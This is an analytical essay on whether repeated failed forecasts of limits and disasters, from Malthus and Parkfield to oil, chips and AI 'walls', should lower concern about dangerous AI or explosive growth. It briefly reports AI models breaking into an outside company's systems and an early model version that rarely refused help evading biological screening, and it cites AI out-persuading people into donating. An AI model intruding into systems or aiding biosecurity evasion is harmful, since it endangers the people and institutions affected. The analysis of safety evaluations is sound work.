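The limit was a precaution in a bill that never became law. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and make sure it could shut the model down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a critical harm, such as a weapon that killed large numbers of people or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The bill would have prohibited release only if the risk was unreasonable, and from 2027 a state agency could have changed the limit.

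None of this is a prediction that a model trained with 10²⁶ operations would be dangerous, so a harmless one would not show that the bill's supporters made a false forecast. A clear X-ray likewise does not show that the doctor was wrong to order it. But a long series of clear results would be a reason to order fewer X-rays, or to require fewer tests of models.

The failed predictions that sceptics have in mind are also hard to find. When a reader on Astral Codex Ten asked for a single example of a falsified prediction about AI danger, the critic who had raised the subject admitted to having no idea where to find one, though a comment thread is not a systematic search. Some campaigners have also proposed strict rules for models no larger than those already in public use. Those proposals now look excessive, and it is fair to criticise a movement for them, but they are unnecessary precautions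 rather than false forecasts.

### The danger levels of 2025 and 2026

By 2026 developers could base their assessments of danger on much more than imagined misuse. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, assigns models to levels according to the harm they could enable. The top level is "Critical", and "High" is the one below it. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance.

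Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the critical level of cyber capability. The company made this declaration as a precaution, before it had finished its tests. It also tightened security and paused work on Astra that did not meet the new rules. It had taken the same approach in 2025, when its models began to show advanced abilities in biology.

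OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, reported that further evaluations had led the company to designate Astra as Critical, the first of its models at that level. OpenAI wrote that Astra, if suitably equipped, could discover unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. Alexander had told readers to expect AI that could hack important systems by the year 2500. Less than two years after his essay, OpenAI announced a model that closely fit this description.

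OpenAI's models are one level lower in biology. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers a model for drug development and biological research that only approved organisations can use. OpenAI rates the model High in biology and chemistry. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it is the same underlying model as GPT-6 Astra, with a looser limit on what it will answer.

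The scoring of one test behind that rating combines measurement with precaution. On questions about dangerous biological knowledge, GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2 percent and answered 63.3 percent correctly. GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4 percent and answered 78.3 percent correctly. Both results fall below OpenAI's 80 percent guideline for the High level. But safety training can make a model refuse questions it could answer, so OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as correct. This adjustment raised GPT-Rosalind-6's score to 85 percent and put it above the guideline on three of four tests, though OpenAI says the tests do not fully measure the ability to cause biological harm.

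A dangerous ability also does not necessarily lead to disaster, because developers have safeguards, possible targets have defences, and few people want to cause mass harm. Smaller harms have occurred. For example, other OpenAI models had already broken into an outside company's systems by the time OpenAI announced its concerns about Astra. Sceptics are still correct that no AI system has caused a catastrophe, but they can no longer dismiss the abilities behind the warnings as imaginary.

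If the declared levels keep rising and no catastrophe follows, the declarations may come to look like false alarms. *The Lemoine Effect*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which warns of human extinction from AI, argues that this has already happened to researchers, who first saw troubling behaviour in weak systems that threatened nobody and became used to it. The essay also argues that any single event is unlikely to be alarming enough to change minds.

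People may well become too relaxed, but a release without serious harm is still evidence. If millions use a model at the High level and no serious harm results, the safeguards at that level are probably working. This is weaker evidence about the next model the further that model's capabilities go beyond the current one's, which testers can partly measure. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an outside assessment of the model that OpenAI released on 17 November, found it highly capable in biology but not a distinct step beyond earlier models. The good record of those earlier models is therefore more reassuring about GPT-6.2 than surviving a 500-milligram dose was about taking 1,000 milligrams.

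The same assessment found a problem that counting uneventful releases would not have revealed. Developers put filters around a model and also train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests. With the filters switched off, an early version of GPT-6.2 rarely refused to help with evading biological screening, unlike earlier models in the same test. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every time, and versions with all the safeguards of the public release had refused throughout. The model's abilities had hardly changed, but one layer of protection had become weaker, and OpenAI learned of this because the assessors tested that layer separately.

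## How cycle arguments and threshold arguments have fared

People who dismiss a warning because earlier ones came to nothing are making a cycle argument. They expect the next round to end where it began, as past rounds did. Alexander's doctor was making a threshold argument, that the earlier rounds proved little because the dose grew each time. Forecasters have applied both arguments to food, earthquakes, metals, oil and computer chips, and both have failed badly at times.

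### Malthus and the end of a long cycle

In 1798 the English economist Thomas Malthus argued that living standards could not improve for long. When people produced more food, they had more children and more of those children survived, until the larger population brought wages back down. Mother Jones' *Yes, the Luddites Were Wrong. But So Was Thomas Malthus* says he was right about all of human history until about then. His followers could have pointed to the plough, the printing press and other inventions that had not made life better, but they would have been wrong about the steam engine. The article uses this example to answer people who dismiss fears about automation by mentioning the Luddites.

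English records show the cycle clearly. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) compares the real wages of unskilled building workers with population from 1250 onwards. Between 1300 and 1450, the Black Death and other plagues halved the population, and real wages rose substantially. The population then recovered and wages fell. By 1630 both were almost exactly back at their 1300 levels.

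The simplest version of their model is

wage = (1 − α) × A × (Z ÷ L)^α,

where L is the number of workers, Z is the fixed amount of land, A is productivity, and α measures how strongly crowding on the land lowers wages. If α is one half, doubling the population cuts wages by 29 percent unless productivity rises. If productivity had grown between 1300 and 1630, the same population would have earned more at the end than at the start. It didn't, so Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that productivity had not grown.

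They estimate that productivity then rose by about 2 percent a decade from 1600 to 1800 and 5 percent a decade from 1810 to 1860. By the time Malthus published, it had risen by nearly half. He had little chance of noticing, because the population was growing quickly and wages stagnated through the eighteenth century. With α at one half, productivity growth of 2 percent a decade takes 175 years to offset the fall in wages from one doubling of the population. Flat wages were therefore consistent with both no progress and two centuries of progress, and telling the two apart required studying wages and population together.

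The limit also loosened. Once steam engines ran on coal, producing energy no longer took much land, so α fell. At an α of 0.2, doubling the population lowers wages by only 13 percent. The mechanism Malthus described still operated in his lifetime, and Bouscasse and colleagues attribute the stagnation of wages in those years to it. But it was weakening, and productivity growth was about to speed up.

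Suggested origins for the growth include the decline of feudalism, wider trade, and printing, which encouraged literacy. Printing is also on the Mother Jones list of inventions that changed nothing. Both claims could be true, since an invention can leave wages unchanged for generations and still add to the knowledge that later raises them.

Researchers dispute the starting date. The economic historian Gregory Clark's estimates imply that English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, while other researchers find slow growth from the thirteenth century on. It is clearer that the record contained few cycles. After a plague, the population took more than a century to recover half of its loss, so the period from 1300 to 1630 gave anyone who trusted the pattern only one complete example.

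### The earthquake that came late

Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck near Parkfield, on California's San Andreas fault, in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, on average 21.9 years apart. Bakun and Lindh (1985), in *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, combined this regularity with a physical threshold. They assumed that plate movement loads the fault by 2.8 centimetres a year and that each earthquake releases about 60 centimetres. Reloading the fault should then take 60 ÷ 2.8, or about 21 years.

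In the model, an earthquake could come early if a smaller shock triggered it, but it could not come late, because the fault had to break once the stress reached the fault's strength. The model predicted the next earthquake for 1988, with a 95 percent range of 5.2 years either side, but it came in 2004.

The range was so narrow partly because Bakun and Lindh fitted their line to the dates without the 1934 earthquake, which had come a decade early. The gaps between earthquakes ran from 12 to 32 years. Treating all five gaps as samples from one bell-shaped distribution widens the 95 percent range to roughly 20 years either side of 1988, which includes 2004. That forecast would have been correct but too wide to be much help in deciding when to prepare.

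The 2004 earthquake does not show that the original forecast was right but late. Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, argue that it differed in character from the predicted earthquake and that some earthquake fitting the general description was reasonably likely to happen by chance.

Parkfield is also discouraging for anyone who hopes to see a threshold coming. Scientists planned the experiment around instruments such as lasers that could detect a change of one millimetre over several kilometres. *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake* (Bakun, Aagaard and colleagues, 2005) reports that the earthquake had no obvious precursors. Monitoring for signs of an approaching threshold is useful only if those signs appear before the threshold is reached.

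### Faults that were quiet for a reason

The reasoning used at Parkfield also produced a forecast for the whole Pacific rim. According to the seismic gap hypothesis, a large earthquake releases the stress on a stretch of fault and makes it safe for a while, and the danger then grows with each quiet year. In 1979 McCann and colleagues used this idea to sort 125 zones by their potential for a large earthquake, from red (highest) through orange to green (lowest).

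Kagan and Jackson (1991), in *Seismic Gap Hypothesis*, tested the forecast against more than 40 large earthquakes from its first ten years and rejected it. Rong, Jackson and Kagan (2003), in *Seismic Gaps and Earthquakes*, repeated the test with twenty years of data. About 48 percent of the orange and green zones had an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more. If red zones had been one and a half times as likely to have one, about 12 of the 17 should have had one, but only four or five did, depending on the catalogue. At that rate, the chance of so few was about 1 in 3,000. When Rong and colleagues counted every large earthquake instead of every affected zone, the red zones were significantly less active than the green ones.

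Supporters of the hypothesis had objected that the 1979 forecast covered only earthquakes of magnitude 7.5 or greater. Even counting only those, the red zones had fewer earthquakes than the hypothesis implied, and the chance of so low a count was 2 percent.

All of this is consistent with the physical theory. Strain does build up along faults, and earthquakes release it. Rong and colleagues reject only the further claim that one large earthquake delays the next. They also note that Harry Reid, who developed the theory after the San Francisco earthquake of 1906, speculated in 1910 that scientists might predict the times of earthquakes from the strain, but left this out of his next paper on the theory a year later.

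The quiet zones probably stayed quiet for two reasons. Large earthquakes often come in clusters, so a recent one can mean a higher risk nearby. A long silence can also mean that a zone seldom produces large earthquakes. Each quiet year adds strain, but, as in Laplace's rule, it also makes a low underlying rate more believable. Around the Pacific, this may have outweighed the added strain.

Jackson and Kagan (2011), in *Characteristic earthquakes and seismic gaps*, call simple versions of the theory "no longer tenable" and note that nobody had yet stated the modified versions in a form that could be rigorously tested against data. Readers of Alexander's essay made the same complaint about a doctor who can always say that the next dose might be fatal.

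### A bet on five metals

The biologist Paul Ehrlich took up Malthus's fear in the twentieth century. He expected a growing population to use up the planet's resources and drive up their prices. The economist Julian Simon thought rising prices would lead people to find new supplies and use less, which would bring prices down again.

In 1980 Simon and Ehrlich bet on whether the prices of five metals would rise or fall over ten years, after inflation. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) gives the terms. Ehrlich chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and they put $200 on each. If a metal's price fell by 24 percent, for example, Ehrlich would owe Simon $48 for it, and if it rose by 24 percent, Simon would owe Ehrlich the same. By 1990 all five had become cheaper, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.

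The result of the Simon–Ehrlich bet depended heavily on the decade, though many people took Ehrlich's cheque as proof that scarcity was no threat. *Luck or Skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2009) replays the bet for each of the 98 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2007. Ehrlich wins 61.2 percent of them, and the 1980s are among his 15 worst periods. *Better lucky than good* (Emmett and Grabowski, 2022) analyses the bet as an investment and also concludes that Ehrlich should usually win if he chose his portfolio carefully. *The Simon–Ehrlich bet re‐examined* (Pooley and Tupy, 2020) leaves out war years and finds the opposite, with Simon winning 69.9 percent of the time between 1900 and 2019. When Our World in Data scored each metal separately by decade, the two men were about even.

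These percentages rest on less evidence than they seem to. A period that starts in 1950 shares nine of its ten years with one that starts in 1951, so the 98 periods contain only about ten separate decades. Winning six out of ten would not be unusual if coin tosses decided the results. Wars and recessions can also move metal prices far more in ten years than gradual depletion does.

The longer record supports Simon. Our World in Data reports that prices are not much different from 1900, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel. Depletion has accumulated throughout, but so have the discoveries and better methods that offset it. Stable prices show that these have kept up with depletion so far, but not how long they will continue to do so.

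### Hubbert's peak

M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, made a more careful threshold argument about oil in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (1956). He reasoned that the production rate of any finite resource has to begin and end at zero, and that total production can't exceed the amount that exists. He estimated that the United States would produce 150 billion barrels of crude oil in all. It had already produced about 52.5 billion, half in the first 80 years and half in the next 16. With production growing that fast, a long history of plentiful oil was weak evidence about future supply.

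Hubbert could find no plausible production curve that peaked much later than 1965, because about a third of the estimated total oil was already gone and output was still rising. Adding 50 billion barrels to the total, eight times the amount in the giant East Texas field, delayed the peak only to about 1970.

American oil production did peak in 1970, at 3.5 billion barrels. It then fell for 38 years, to 1.8 billion, and the decline made Hubbert's reputation as a prophet (Deming, *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*, 2023). After 2008, new technology, chiefly horizontal drilling combined with hydraulic fracturing, made it profitable to extract oil from shale rock, and production passed its 1970 level in 2018. *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026), from the US government's energy statistics agency, the EIA, reports a record 13.7 million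 barrels a day for 2025, or about 5 billion a year, and forecasts slightly more for 2026.

The long decline in US oil production could not show whether the country was running out of oil or only of the oil that existing methods could extract at a profit. It seemed to confirm the first explanation, but it was equally likely under both. Hubbert's own paper contained a better clue. Oil production in Illinois had peaked and declined for about 25 years before geologists began to search with seismographs, and output then rose to a second, much higher peak. Hubbert expected a third peak in Illinois but drew only one for the whole country. He thought better recovery methods would slow the decline after the national peak, not reverse it.

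Deming also blames Hubbert's politics, since Hubbert had campaigned in the 1930s for a society run by technical experts. His politics may help explain his confidence, but the Illinois curve is the better criticism because it shows what the forecast left out.

### The end of Moore's law

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the expected pace to a doubling every two years. People have long been predicting the end of this trend, known as Moore's law.

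Some of the predicted limits were real. The power a transistor uses when it switches is proportional to

capacitance × voltage² × switching speed.

Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor of 1.4. Capacitance and voltage each fall by that factor and speed rises by it, so the transistor uses half the power. It also takes up half the area, so the chip gives off as much heat per square millimetre as before. This worked for decades, but voltage can't keep falling, because at low voltages transistors leak too much current when they are off. With the voltage fixed, each transistor uses as much power as before in half the space, so the heat per square millimetre doubles with every generation.

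One threshold forecast about computer chips was right about both the limit and the date. In 2001 Patrick Gelsinger of Intel warned that, if trends continued, chips would match the power density of a nuclear reactor by 2005. In 2004 Intel abandoned its planned 4-gigahertz Pentium 4 and turned to chips with several processors. Clock speeds had risen nearly fortyfold in the previous ten years, but over the next twenty the fastest desktop chips went only from 3.8 gigahertz to about 6.

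Programs that have to run one step at a time stopped getting faster at the old rate, but tasks that split into many parallel pieces, such as training neural networks, gained from extra processors. This is one reason the computing power used for AI kept growing.

Engineers got around other limits. In 1999 Paul Packan of Intel warned in the journal *Science* that some of the coming problems with transistors had no known solution. By the early 2000s, the insulating layer inside a transistor was only about five atoms thick and leaked current. In 2007 Intel replaced the layer with a hafnium-based material that could be thicker. Chip makers also learned to print features much smaller than the wavelength of the light they used, and later switched to light with a far shorter wavelength.

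Despite its past successes, Moore's law cannot hold forever, because no transistor can be smaller than an atom. In 2015 Intel said that its own doubling time had lengthened to about two and a half years. A critic who had predicted the law's end every year since 1975 would have been wrong about most of the dates, despite being right that it will end.

### Claims that AI has hit a wall

AI developers have relied heavily on scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that ten times as much computing power lowered a language model's prediction error by about 11 percent. Each further 11 percent reduction requires ten times as much computing power as the last, so returns diminish from the start. People who argue about whether scaling will hit a "wall" often mean different things by the word. They may mean that prediction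 error stops falling, that the next step costs more than anyone will pay, or that better prediction no longer produces more useful systems.

The psychologist Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022. He argued that larger models were still unreliable and made things up, and that progress would require combining them with older methods based on explicit rules. A year later OpenAI released GPT-4, which was much more capable than its predecessors. Marcus had a point about reliability, since later models have also made things up, but deep learning had not hit a wall.

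In 2022, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that AI developers could run out of high-quality training text before 2026. In 2024 they moved the expected date to between 2026 and 2032, partly because developers could reuse text several times and make good use of carefully filtered web pages. The revision delayed the predicted shortage but did not rule it out, because the amount of human writing is still finite.

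The claim returned in November 2024, with better evidence. News organisations reported that OpenAI's next large model had improved less than the company hoped. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, had levelled off. OpenAI released the model as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and within two months announced that it would end developers' access, because a much cheaper model did similar work.

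By then, however, developers had found another way to use computing power. They trained models to reason at length before answering. In December 2024 one of these models, OpenAI's o3, scored 87.5 percent on a set of abstract puzzles, up from about 5 percent for GPT-4o. Less than two years later, OpenAI was treating Astra as a critical cybersecurity risk.

The critics of 2024 were therefore largely right about one method and wrong if they expected AI progress to stall. Hubbert made a similar mistake about oil, but the replacement for the old fields took decades to arrive, while OpenAI had released its first reasoning model two months before the reports appeared. People who now say that scaling never hit a wall are counting the new training methods as scaling, and if every successor counts, no evidence could show that they were wrong.

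### The same inference on both sides

Many people who expect rapid AI progress mock those who keep predicting that progress will stall, and many who expect AI to be safe do the same to those who keep predicting a disaster. Both groups reason that the predicted event has failed to happen several times, so it probably won't happen next time. In both cases the record is also cumulative, because each generation of models goes beyond the last.

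The arithmetic is the same as for Penny's warnings. If a critic gives each new generation a 20 percent chance of stalling, and a warner gives each one a 20 percent chance of disaster, a listener who initially trusts both equally should lose trust in them at the same rate as generations pass without either outcome. Anyone who accepts this inference in only one case should explain why it fails in the other.

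There can be good reasons to treat the two differently. A stall shows up in test results within a year or two, while a dangerous ability may go unused for longer. The consequences of a mistake also differ, as they did for Grace's lookout, but that affects how people should act, not how likely the event is.

Predictions that AI progress will hit a wall are also connected to warnings that AI will become dangerous, because progress that stopped early enough would never reach a dangerous level. Each failed prediction of a wall therefore removes one way the warnings could have turned out to be unnecessary. Someone who dismisses both has to believe that capabilities will keep growing without ever becoming dangerous. That may be true, but the past failures of both kinds of prediction do not establish it.

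### Why the forecasts failed

The failures had different causes, and these matter more for AI than the number of failures does.

| Forecast | What happened | Main cause of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Living standards can't rise for long (1798) | They rose and stayed up | Productivity was accumulating, and coal loosened the limit set by land |
| Long-quiet faults are the most dangerous (1979) | They were no more active than others | No threshold that the length of the quiet could reveal |
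| Metals will be dearer by 1990 | They were cheaper | New supplies and substitutes, plus the choice of decade |
| Parkfield earthquake before 1993 | It came in 2004 | Probably a real threshold, but the wrong date |
| US oil output falls for good after about 1970 | It reached new records from 2018 | New methods moved the limit |
| AI hits a wall (2022) | Larger models kept improving | No wall at that scale |
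| AI hits a wall (2024) | Progress continued | A new training method moved the limit |

When a forecast fails because the threshold it predicted did not exist, the failure is evidence against the theory behind it. If the forecast got the date wrong, that is a reason to widen the range of possible dates, but not to be less concerned. Limits that move are the most common cause of failure in the table and the hardest to apply to warnings about dangerous AI.

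People pushed back the limits on oil and chips because they earned money by doing so. EIA reports that American crude sold for an average of $84 a barrel in 2026 through August, while producers in the two largest basins of the country's main oil region needed $63 to $69 to break even, so they drilled more. AI companies have an equally strong reason to get past anything that slows their models down. Better safeguards can raise the level at which AI becomes dangerous, but a company doesn't necessarily earn more by paying for them, especially if most of the harm would fall on other people. Engineers' long record of overcoming limits to growth is therefore good evidence that AI progress will get past many obstacles, but much weaker evidence that safety will keep pace.

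The table can't show how often either style of argument fails, because its cases are famous, several of them because a confident forecaster was wrong. Routine forecasts that prove correct, such as a mining company's estimate of when a pit will be empty or a farmer's expectation that spring will follow winter, get little attention. Measuring how often threshold arguments fail would require collecting them before the outcomes were known, including the routine ones, and no such collection covers forecasts of this kind.

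## How much historical analogies should move a forecast about AI

Without a general success rate for cycle or threshold arguments, a forecaster has to judge each historical analogy on its details and then decide how far it should move the forecast. Whether AI will sharply raise economic growth is a good test case, because people on both sides rely on history and some have put numbers on their answers.

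### Five tests for an analogy

The cases of shelves, railways, faults and computer chips discussed so far can be combined into five questions. These questions are not an established method, and nobody has checked whether forecasters who ask them do better.

1. **Does the driving quantity carry over between cases?** If the owner clears the shelf every evening, a count of safe mornings deserves far more trust than if the weight stays on it.
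2. **Is there an independent reason to expect a threshold?** Engineers knew from the physics of transistors that chips would overheat, whatever the past trend looked like.
3. **Can anyone measure the distance to the threshold?** Chip makers could measure the heat that each generation gave off. At Parkfield, the instruments gave no warning.
4. **Does the past recovery depend on something now being used up?** The railway boom of the 1830s ended well for shareholders, but later promoters had to build where traffic was thinner.
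5. **Are the past cases independent of one another?** The 98 ten-year periods over which researchers replayed the Simon–Ehrlich bet contain only about ten separate decades.

The evidence will seldom all point the same way, so it is best to use it to divide probability between two readings of the same history, one as a repeated cycle and the other as a cumulative process approaching a threshold. The exception is a good measurement of the distance to that threshold, which can largely replace the count of past cases.

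### The case that growth will stay near its usual rate

Electricity, cars, aeroplanes, computers and the internet all changed how Americans live and work, but US output per person kept growing at about 2 percent a year. Anyone who puts AI in this reference class should expect it to be useful without speeding up growth. AI might be needed just to keep growth at 2 percent, as these technologies may have been.

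Big technologies also take a long time to produce their benefits. *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, an essay by the economist Brad DeLong, cites Paul David's study of American factories. Inventors had built the electric dynamo by the 1870s, but factories took nearly half a century to reorganise around it.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI to electricity and think it will transform the economy over decades. They divide the process into four stages: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start to use the products, and organisations and laws change to fit. Different factors limit the speed of each stage. AlphaZero, a chess program, surpassed every human player after about three hours of games against itself, whereas developers of self-driving cars have spent more than two decades collecting experience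 on real roads.

*Lab vs. Life*, a review of their essay, repeats their figures on adoption. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The economy in 2026 still looked normal. The journalist Derek Thompson observed in May that growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and jobs and wages were rising for radiologists, who had seemed easy to replace.

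This argument is stronger than a count of past technologies because it explains why change would be gradual. Hospitals and courts will take time to change even if AI is unlike anything before it. The argument also doesn't require AI progress to stall. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, by the same two researchers, says the effects will be gradual even if capabilities advance rapidly.

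Kapoor and Narayanan also expect people to keep a large role, partly because they think human performance is already close to the limit in many fields. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This weakens the prediction about persuasion but doesn't refute it, because Kapoor and Narayanan had already pointed out that people often give to charity willingly.

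### Why replacing labour could be different

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue that past technologies are the wrong guide to AI that can do most or all human work. They define explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by 30 percent, about ten times the usual growth rate.

People who think AI could cause explosive growth accept the argument from history for technologies in general. They would not expect fusion power to cause explosive growth, for example, though it would be valuable. AI that can replace workers is different because a country could use its savings to build more of it. Without such AI, a country can build more factories but not more workers. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly argues that growth would come mainly from adding computing power and robots, whereas in the twentieth century it came from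 technology that made workers more productive.

Erdil and Besiroglu give three routes to explosive growth. In the first, more output pays for more machines and more research, which raise output again. They use the model

output = A × K^β,

where A is the level of technology, K is the stock of machines, including those that replace workers, and β measures how much output rises when K grows. Ideas get harder to find, so doubling research effort eventually raises A by only about 25 percent, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.32. Growth speeds up without limit in the model if β + 0.32 is more than 1. That requires β to be above 0.68, and if twice as many machines produce twice as much, β is 1. This is a feedback loop past a critical value, so it would make full automation a tipping point.

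The second route works even if technology stands still. In another of their models, growth exceeds 30 percent a year if

cost of one digital worker < s^(10/7) × $150,000,

where s is the share of output that the economy invests. They estimate the cost from the price of computing and a guess at how much computing a brain does. The central guess gives $15,000 a worker, and the economy then has to invest 20 percent of its output, which is an ordinary rate. If the brain does ten times as much computing, the cost is $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything. Computing prices have been halving about every two and a half years, which would close that tenfold gap in a little over eight years. The estimate leaves out the cost of robots and assumes that software can match the brain's efficiency, so it shows only that explosive growth is possible at plausible prices.

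The third route is a one-time jump in output. If tasks can moderately replace one another, the bottleneck formula used earlier for research implies that making 90 percent of them almost free multiplies output by 100. Annual growth then depends on how long the jump takes. Spread evenly over 17 years, it gives 31 percent a year. Over 50 years it gives about 10 percent, which is several times the usual rate but not explosive. If people keep a quarter of the tasks, output rises 16-fold, or just under 6 percent a year over 50 years. Someone could therefore accept slow diffusion and still expect growth well above 2 percent, provided machines eventually take over most work.

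Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections, including regulation, shortages of land and energy, and a preference for human service. They judge each one unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. If the objections were independent and each had a 10 percent chance of succeeding, there would be a 61 percent chance that at least one did. They point out that the objections are not independent, since several fail together if it is easy to replace one kind of work with another. They estimate about even odds of explosive growth this century if AI can do nearly all tasks, and call anything below 20 percent unreasonably low. They cite Davidson's 2021 estimate of 30 percent for the same question.

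They also warn that they are extending the models far beyond the conditions in which economists have tested them. The larger uncertainty is whether or when AI will replace most labour. The models only describe what would happen afterwards, and Kapoor and Narayanan's main disagreement is about whether or when it will happen at all.

### A longer history and a nearer one

The five technologies all belong to the industrial era, so they can show how growth varies within that era but not how often one era gives way to another. Robin Hanson's reference class, introduced earlier, covers those transitions. He estimates in IEEE Spectrum that farming economies doubled about every 900 years and industrial economies about every 15. Erdil and Besiroglu describe a 2001 model of Hanson's in which the arrival of machine intelligence raises growth from 4.3 percent a year to roughly 40 percent, the rate at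 which computing was improving.

Hanson's reference class shows that the growth rate can change by a large factor, which a list of twentieth-century inventions cannot show. But it contains too few cases to show that another change is due soon.

Erdil and Besiroglu also use the same long history to argue for caution. Growth rates rose about thirtyfold after farming began, before slowing population growth held them back. Counting this as one obstacle per thirtyfold rise, Erdil and Besiroglu use a version of Laplace's rule to estimate a 40 percent chance that a new obstacle appears before growth rates rise another tenfold. They then lower that estimate because they see plenty of room for expansion. Built-up areas cover only about 1.5 percent of habitable land, and sunlight delivers about a thousand times the energy people use.

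The economist William Nordhaus tested economic data for signs of acceleration, such as faster productivity growth and a rising share of income for capital. As *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains, he thought acceleration depended on how easily information could replace ordinary inputs. If it replaces them easily, fast progress in computing can speed up growth across the whole economy. He concluded in 2021 that growth of 20 percent a year was at least a century away. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) reports that an earlier version of his tests also tended to show that no such acceleration was near.

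Looking for early signs is better than counting old technologies, but the signs may come late. Suppose machines take over 1 percent of the original tasks every year, and output follows the same formula as before.

| Tasks still left to people | Growth in that year |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2% |
| 50% | 4% |
| 20% | 11% |
| 10% | 23% |
| 8% | 31% |

Although automation proceeds at a constant pace, growth stays at or below 4 percent for 50 years and does not pass 30 percent until the 93rd year. Erdil and Besiroglu make the same point about automation in general. Both sides should therefore have expected average growth at this stage, whether in 2026 or in the decades of data that Nordhaus used.

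### When "AI is different" is a fair answer

Critics of dramatic forecasts about AI say that defenders of those forecasts can dismiss any comparison by replying that AI is different. Defenders can respond to a comparison with electricity by saying that electricity could not think, and to a concern about scarce energy or land by saying that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way around the shortage. Because the system does not exist yet, they can assume it has whatever property their argument needs. Historians still disagree about what caused the industrial revolution, despite having the records, and it should be harder to deduce the effects of a machine that nobody has seen.

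This is a fair criticism of some well-known claims. According to Fisher and Severini, the writer Vernor Vinge argued in 1983 that a technological singularity, a point at which progress becomes almost unlimited, was inevitable. He thought that how it would happen could not yet be predicted and was not important. Much earlier, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal production and expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Fisher and Severini conclude that the dispute over AI is mainly about how technology changes history, and that technical knowledge can't settle it.

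Every new case differs from the old ones in some way, but a forecaster who ignored all differences could never notice a threshold. A difference deserves weight if it affects the mechanism that produced the earlier results, and if some observation could show that the difference doesn't exist. Erdil and Besiroglu's argument meets both conditions, while "a superintelligence would solve that" meets neither. Erdil and Besiroglu say which property matters, explain why fusion power lacks it, and estimate a price at which digital workers would be too expensive for the argument to hold.

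The opposite claim, that AI is a normal technology, can be just as hard to test. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual effects do not make AI continuous with past technologies. That is right, because a quantity can rise gradually towards a threshold. Many readers find the normal technology thesis almost tautological, and Kapoor and Narayanan write in their guide that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's view of it. This fits their focus on adoption, but it means that anyone testing the thesis has to look at how firms use AI.

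### Measuring the distance

METR and Epoch AI publish long-running measures of AI ability. METR estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single index.

| Model | METR's 50% time horizon | Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 125.8 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.6 hours | 150 |
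| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 hours | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version, tested March 2026) | At least 16 hours | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | – | 167 |

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the whole period since 2019. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent, and later estimates put the doubling time at about four months. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, its index has recently risen by about 15 points a year, almost twice the pace before April 2024.

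These measures show progress much better than a list of past inventions does, but they have serious limits. METR (May 2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, calls results above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so its measure became least precise when the models improved most. Kapoor and Narayanan add that tasks that are easier to score automatically tend to resemble professional work less. The earlier figures on coding activity and software releases showed the same gap.

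The main problem is that nobody has agreed which value on either scale would change the economy. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would go from 16 hours to a month of work in 13 months and to a year of work in 28 months. Either might be enough to speed up growth, but perhaps neither would be, since models that fail half the time still need supervision. The units of Epoch's index are arbitrary. If growth took off at 200 points, the index would get there in a little over two years at the recent pace, compared with almost nine years for 300 points.

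Progress toward full automation can also be measured in computing power. Erdil and Besiroglu report that, on the largest plausible estimate, full automation would require ten billion times as much training compute as AI's first noticeable effect on the economy. If training compute grew fourfold a year, developers would reach that level about 17 years after the first effect, or sooner with better methods. But the gap could be smaller, and it is not clear that AI has had that first effect yet.

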